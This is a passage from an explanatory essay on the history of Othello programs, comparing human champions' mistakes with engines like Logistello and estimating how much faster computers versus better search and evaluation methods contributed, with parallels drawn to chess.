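| 1996, Murakami v. Nicolet | 50–13, 35–29 | 37 and 6 |
| 2025, Kurita v. Takanashi | 49–15, 33–31 | 34 and 2 |

The averages are 23 discs in 1980, about 22 in 1996 and 18 in 2025, but each final had only two games, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The measure can also miss large mistakes, because in a game that ends 33–31, both players' mistakes may have nearly cancelled out. Murakami says that his opponent in 1996, Stéphane Nicolet, was exhausted and seemed resigned to losing.

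The figures show that the best players are still far from perfect. Yusuke Takanashi was ranked first in the world when he lost the opening game of the 2025 final, and he lost at least 34 discs through mistakes in that game. Against Logistello, Murakami lost an average of 24 more discs a game through mistakes than the program did, which is about the margin by which finalists lose to each other. Logistello stood out by winning every game.

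Mistakes are harder to measure in the first half of a game. According to Computational Complexity (2023), a blog on theoretical computer science, the proof that Othello is a draw "weakly" solves the game, meaning that it covers perfect play from the starting position but not from every position that people might reach. A program can calculate exactly how much a late mistake worsens a player's result, but it usually has to estimate the effect of an early one.

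### Training with programs today

In November 2025, Takanashi and Shiku Shimomura drew a first-round World Championship game in which, according to computer analysis, neither player lost a disc through a mistake. Plowman (2025) describes the game in *The Catch-22 Perfect Storm* and suggests that both players had memorised all 60 moves.

A player can use a program to work out a line of play that ends in a draw, then memorise it. A player who follows the line cannot lose, and an opponent who doesn't know it will probably make a mistake. If both players know the line, they play it through to the draw. Leaving it early might produce a real contest, but at that point neither player can tell how much the other has learned. By the time they can tell, few squares are left, and a player who leaves the line risks losing to an opponent who can calculate the rest. Plowman calls such games incredibly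 rare, but they could hardly have happened in 1980, when no program could analyse an opening to the end of the game.

Cerf believes a player now has to practise against a good program to do well in tournaments, because some opponents will have done so. He had an early version of this advantage himself, since he owned a home computer and wrote a program that searched records of human games for wins the players had missed.

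Some players think memorising openings has gone too far. Carlo Affatigato (2025), who writes for the World Othello Federation, compares the study of openings to a drug addiction. Later, in *Happy Othello*, he calls the standard drawing lines "long memory exercises" and recommends stranger openings (Affatigato, 2026). Another remedy is XOT, a form of Othello in which the first eight moves are chosen at random from a list of 10,784 nearly even openings. Thirty people played in a European XOT championship in Dortmund in 2026. Affatigato (2026) found that even top players lost much more easily there than in ordinary tournaments, which suggests that modern players owe some of their accuracy to memory.

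Even with this help, the best human players seem to be no better than a program that searches to a modest depth. *OLIVAW* (Norelli and Panconesi, 2021) reports that accomplished players generally rate Edax, searching ten plies ahead, as at least about equal to the best humans. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, and that version of Edax also searches deeper as the endgame approaches.

Results from their own program, OLIVAW, are a small check on it. OLIVAW uses a neural network and examined only 1,000 positions per move when it played Michele Borassi, a former world champion, in January 2019. Borassi won 2–1. The same version of OLIVAW lost to ten-ply Edax by a roughly similar proportion, 7–3, though three games against a person are too few to prove much. Borassi won the last game with a surprising move at c1, with 18 squares empty. It was the only move that avoided defeat, and he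 spent more than a third of his time on it.

Logistello normally searched at least ten plies too, and Edax evaluates positions in almost the same way. If the players' opinion of Edax is right, the Logistello of 1997 was probably at least as strong as the champions of about 2020, who had spent years training with programs. In that case, Murakami probably did not lose simply because he was a weak champion, and a stronger player of his time probably could not have beaten Logistello either.

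### Whether the champions improved before 1997

Players outside Japan almost certainly improved. Cerf says that most players of his day were "clever but not deeply knowledgeable", and that he is not in the same class as the best players now. The second remark compares him with people trained by modern programs, so it is weak evidence about the 1990s. Results are better evidence. By Cerf's account, no Japanese player had lost an international game before the 1980 championship. By 1999 Americans had won three world titles and French players two, and in 1996 Edmead came close to knocking out Murakami. Unless the Japanese champions had become weaker, players elsewhere had caught up a good deal.

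It is less clear how much the Japanese champions improved. They had more opponents, more books and, by the 1990s, strong programs to study. Murakami wrote in 2000 that leading players analysed openings as far as move 20 or 30, and sometimes beyond. All this work probably made them stronger, but measuring how much would require checking many championship games.

Cerf's verdict is a poor guide to the later champions because the standard of play was rising. He knew the American game best, and in 1981 American players were much weaker than Japanese players. BILL's win over Rose is better evidence on this point, although it was only one game. Rose finished second in the world in 1981 and first in 2001, so he was probably close to championship standard when he lost to BILL between those years.

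## What the game's structure, faster computers and better programs each contributed

The structure of Othello can explain why programs became strong early, but not why they kept improving, because the rules were the same in 1997 as in 1981. The improvement came from faster computers and better methods. Programmers usually changed both at once, but a few tests and tournament results help to separate their effects.

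### A smaller tree than chess

A typical Othello position has about 10 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so the difference in the number of positions to search grows with every ply. The table shows the estimated minimum size of an alpha-beta search to 13 plies in each game, assuming perfect move ordering. *Frequently asked questions about the match* gives 13 plies as the approximate search depth of both Logistello and Deep Blue.

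| | Othello | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in a typical position | 10 | 35 |
| Fewest leaves in a 13-ply search | 11 million | 66 billion |
| Positions per second in 1997 | 160,000 (Logistello) | 200 million (Deep Blue) |
| Time needed | 69 seconds | 5½ minutes |

The times are approximate, because neither program ordered its moves perfectly and both had ways of skipping positions. But they show how an ordinary PC could search as deeply as a machine with hundreds of special-purpose chess chips. If the PC had examined chess positions as fast as it examined Othello positions, it would have reached only about eight plies in those 69 seconds.

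Buro estimated that competing with the world chess champion took hardware equivalent to about 2,000 ordinary PCs. This may be too low, since Deep Blue's chips did more work on each position. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, thought an ordinary computer would need about 40,000 instructions to do the same work on one position. Logistello's 200 MHz processor used about 1,250 clock cycles on each position.

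A small game tree does not guarantee that a program will win, however. Checkers has a smaller tree than Othello, yet Chinook did not win a game against Marion Tinsley in 1994, even though it searched at least 19 plies on average.

### How much of the game needed judgement

Pieces in chess and checkers can move back and forth, so a search may never reach the end of the game. The checkers program Chinook relied on a database of all 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces to play endings perfectly. An Othello program doesn't need such a database because each move fills a square, which limits how many moves are left to search.

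Logistello could usually calculate whether it was winning once 22 to 26 squares were empty, between moves 35 and 39. It needed to evaluate positions well only before then, and its opening book covered much of that part of the game. In its second game against Nakajima, the book lasted until move 29. That left five to nine moves, about half of them Nakajima's, before Logistello could probably solve the game.

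Even for those few moves, the evaluation function did not have to predict very far ahead. A 13-ply search from the position after move 29 reaches positions with 18 empty squares, and Logistello's selective search went 5 to 10 plies deeper. The book moves depended on estimates, but the program could compute those between games, when it had far more time than during a game.

IAGO had no opening book and could not solve the rest of the game until about move 46, so it relied on its evaluation of positions for the first three-quarters of the game. At move 30, its search typically stopped with about 25 squares still empty.

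Faster computers account for much of the improvement in the endgame. IAGO could find a win with 15 squares empty, and Logistello could do so with 22 to 26. If each extra square makes the search two to three times as long, a computer 640 times as fast could solve positions with six to nine more empty squares in the same time. Better search methods probably account for the rest. Programmers also kept making endgame code faster on the same machines. By 2000, according to Buro, Jan de Graaf had written code that at least doubled the speed on Intel processors.

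Solving the endgame earlier was useful, but IAGO already had a large advantage there in 1981. People often make mistakes with five squares empty, while IAGO played perfectly with 13 empty. If endgame skill had been enough to beat the champions, programs would have been clearly ahead by then, but they still lacked a reliable way to reach a winning position.

### How many plies the extra speed bought

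IAGO took an average of 3.95 milliseconds to evaluate a position, or about 250 evaluations a second. Logistello's 160,000 positions a second were about 640 times as many. IAGO's search grew about fourfold with each ply, so the extra speed was worth

ln 640 / ln 4 ≈ 4.7 plies

This is only an estimate, because the two speeds measure slightly different things. IAGO's figure counts only leaf evaluations, while Logistello's may include positions higher in the tree, which make up about a quarter of all positions when the branching factor is four. IAGO also spent time on other work, and in practice it examined only about 170 leaves a second.

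Some of the increase also came from better code. IAGO spent most of its evaluation time counting legal moves, and everything else took half a millisecond per position. If tables like BILL's had cut the counting time to zero, IAGO could have evaluated 2,000 positions a second on the same computer. That is an upper limit, since looking up tables takes time too.

| Basis for the comparison | Speed ratio | Extra plies |
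|---|---|---|
| IAGO's evaluations and all of Logistello's positions | 640 | 4.7 |
| Leaves that IAGO examined in practice | 940 | 4.9 |
| Only the leaves among Logistello's positions | 480 | 4.5 |
| IAGO with free counting of legal moves | 80 | 3.2 |

On a 1997 PC, IAGO would have searched about 11 plies instead of 6.3. That is within the 10 to 15 plies that Logistello searched in every line, but well short of the 18 to 23 it reached in selected lines. Assuming a PC twice as fast would add only half a ply, so the estimate depends little on the exact speed.

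Those extra plies were probably worth less than IAGO's first six. In experiments with Othello and checkers programs, each additional ply had helped less than the one before, whereas early results in chess suggested a steady gain. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) tested the trade-off between deeper search and better knowledge in all three games and concluded that the chess results were misleading and reflected peculiarities of chess and its programs. If so, faster computers alone would have improved IAGO by less and less.

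### The machine and the code, 1993 to 1997

Buro's records can be used to work out how much of Logistello's increase in speed came from the computer and how much from the program. *Tournament Results* gives a rough speed for each computer relative to a 33 MHz 486 PC, and Buro lists how many positions the program searched per second in the middle game.

| Year and computer | Speed of the computer | Positions per second | Positions per unit of speed |
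|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, SPARC 10 workstation | 4 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 1997, 200 MHz Pentium Pro | 14 | 160,000 | 11,400 |
| 1997, DEC Alpha workstation | 23 | 280,000 | 12,200 |

Logistello ran ten times as fast on the Pentium Pro as on the SPARC, but the computer was only 3.5 times as fast, so the program itself had become nearly three times as efficient. A comparison using the Alpha gives almost the same result. This suggests that more efficient code also accounts for a fair part of the 640-fold increase in speed since IAGO.

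Better evaluation of positions and more selective search probably mattered even more over those four years. Buro equated the 1997 evaluation function with a tenfold increase in speed, and the full version of ProbCut with a 25-fold increase. Multiplying these by the threefold gain in efficiency would give the equivalent of a computer about 750 times as fast. The true figure may be lower, because Buro measured the improvements separately, in games between versions of one program, and some of their benefits may overlap. But even a tenth of that figure would be far more than faster computers contributed.

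### Good programs on slow computers

The 1980 tournament at Northwestern showed that neither deep search nor a large computer could make up for a poor program. The tournaments of the 1990s are more informative because the computers' approximate speeds are known. The table compares Logistello with one rival in each of five events.

| Tournament | Logistello's computer | Logistello's points | Rival and its computer | Rival's points | Games each |
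|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn, 1993 | 4 | 12.5 | Keyano, 4 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Courchelettes, 1994 | 4 | 7 | Polygon, 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Paderborn, 1995 | 6 | 13 | Keyano, 56 | 8 | 13 |
| IOS Open I, 1996 | 7 | 6 | Keyano, 56 | 5 | 7 |
| IOS Open I, 1997 | 14 | 7 | Hannibal, 9 | 9.5 | 10 |

In 1993 Logistello finished three points ahead of Keyano on an identical computer. Two years later Keyano ran on a computer about nine times as fast as Logistello's but finished five points behind. Keyano's real advantage was less than ninefold because its computer divided the search between eight processors, which wastes some of their work, but it should still have been worth about one extra ply of search.

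Hannibal's result in 1997 shows that Logistello could also lose to a program on a slower computer. A few events with different opponents are not enough to calculate exactly how much extra speed could make up for less skill, but a several-fold difference in speed was clearly not decisive among the leading programs.

### BILL on a 1997 computer

Running an old program on a new machine is the best test of whether faster hardware made the difference. Buro did this with BILL before Logistello's match against Murakami. In five-minute games on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, BILL searched eight or nine plies and was about as strong as a version of Logistello that searched only three.

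Logistello's better methods were therefore worth five or six plies. At a branching factor of four, searching 5.5 plies deeper takes about 2,000 times as much work. Buro's rule of two plies for each tenfold increase in speed gives a figure closer to 600. Either figure is comparable to the whole increase in speed between IAGO and Logistello, and BILL was already much better than IAGO. If the three-ply version kept its full opening book and endgame search, those contributed some of the gain, along with its evaluation function. ProbCut probably contributed very little, because a three-ply search leaves almost nothing to skip.

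Buro's test also makes it less likely that BILL had overtaken the champions by 1990, though it included no games against people. BILL had searched an average of about eight plies in the middle game when Lee and Mahajan were developing it, so the five-minute games on a faster computer probably gave a fair picture of its strength around 1990. Buro considered the three-ply Logistello mediocre by the human standards of 1997. He suggested that either human players had improved considerably or people had overrated the early programs on unreliable evidence.

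BILL would have done better with the two hours per player that Murakami and Logistello had, which is 24 times as long as five minutes and enough to search about 2.3 plies deeper. Despite the test result, then, BILL on a 1997 computer might have given Murakami a good game. But two extra plies would probably not have closed a gap of five or six plies, so BILL is unlikely to have won as easily as Logistello did.

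The result of the opposite experiment, running Logistello on IAGO's computer, can only be estimated. Allowing for more efficient code, Logistello would have searched about four plies less deeply on the slower machine. That would have left a full search of roughly 6 to 11 plies in a half-hour game, with deeper searches of selected lines. Memory would have been a problem, since the computer had room for 512K words and Logistello had about 1.2 million weights, but the program could have loaded the tables for one or two stages of the game at a time.

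Judging by accomplished players' opinion of ten-ply Edax, that version might have been close to championship strength. An 11-ply IAGO, with an evaluation function worse than BILL's, would probably have been much weaker. The methods developed after 1981 therefore seem to have added more to playing strength than the faster computer did. Buro also attributes Logistello's strength "mainly" to his new methods, and although he had an interest in saying so, the tests support him.

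### Why the methods needed faster computers

But Buro could not have developed those methods on a 1981 computer. Each player had five to ten minutes per game, so the 60,000 training games took 10,000 to 20,000 hours if the programs used all their time. In 1993 Logistello searched 16,000 positions a second, 64 times as many as IAGO. At IAGO's speed, games of the same quality would have taken roughly 70 to 150 years.

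A programmer in 1981 could have used fewer games, as Lee and Mahajan did a few years later, or records of human games, but a small collection cannot provide reliable values for more than a million weights. Fitting the weights alone took 30 hours on a late-1990s PC and would have taken months or years on IAGO's computer.

Berliner's view that speed was the most important trend is partly right. Faster computers made Logistello somewhat stronger during a game by letting it search deeper. They probably helped more before the game, by making it practical to play the training games, fit the weights and extend the opening book.

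### The same question in chess

Researchers have measured hardware's contribution more often in chess, with very different results. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares chess programs' ratings with the computing power they used. It attributes only 12 per cent of the variation in performance to everything else, including better algorithms. Because computers and algorithms improved over the same decades, this kind of comparison can overstate the contribution of computing power.

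Another study, by Katja Grace in 2013, estimated how much each doubling of hardware speed should have helped and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace concluded that overall, across chess, Go and several other fields, better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware. Grace thought these estimates were probably optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure progress on problems where it is fast.

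A third approach is closer to Buro's test of BILL. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates how well Stockfish 8, a much later chess program, would have played at the speeds of older computers. Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, but the programs that existed at the time did not reach it on a PC until about 2006. By this estimate, better methods would have brought PCs to that level about nine years earlier.

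This estimate implies that chess needed the equivalent of 2,000 PCs in 1997 partly because its tree is larger and partly because nobody yet knew how to write a program as good as Stockfish. Logistello needed only one PC partly because Buro had already found very effective methods for Othello. However, the programmers of both Stockfish and Logistello developed them with faster computers than the ones in the comparison, so it might not have been possible to develop Stockfish's methods in 1997.

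### The work involved, and the time it took

Rosenbloom spent about five person-months on IAGO, with advice from Berliner and help from a few colleagues. Buro worked on Logistello's code from 1992 to 1998. Deep Blue took a team eight years at IBM, after about four years of earlier work. Chinook had five main developers.

IAGO took little work to build, which supports the view that Othello suits computers. Brockington adds that it is easy to write an Othello program that beats its programmer, although most first attempts have serious flaws. Reaching Logistello's level took years, even for a programmer who could build on IAGO and BILL. The game's structure made early progress easy, but later progress depended much more on finding better methods.

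Programs also took less time to cross the range of human skill in Othello (at most about 24 years) than in chess (about 49) or checkers (about 38). The chess and checkers figures are approximate, because AI Impacts considers its checkers data somewhat unreliable and counts chess from a 1957 rating with no clear source to 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best person's. The order fits Othello's late start better than the size of the games, since checkers has the smallest game tree of the three but took longer than Othello. The comparison cannot show whether faster computers or search methods borrowed from chess helped more, because Othello programmers had both from the beginning.
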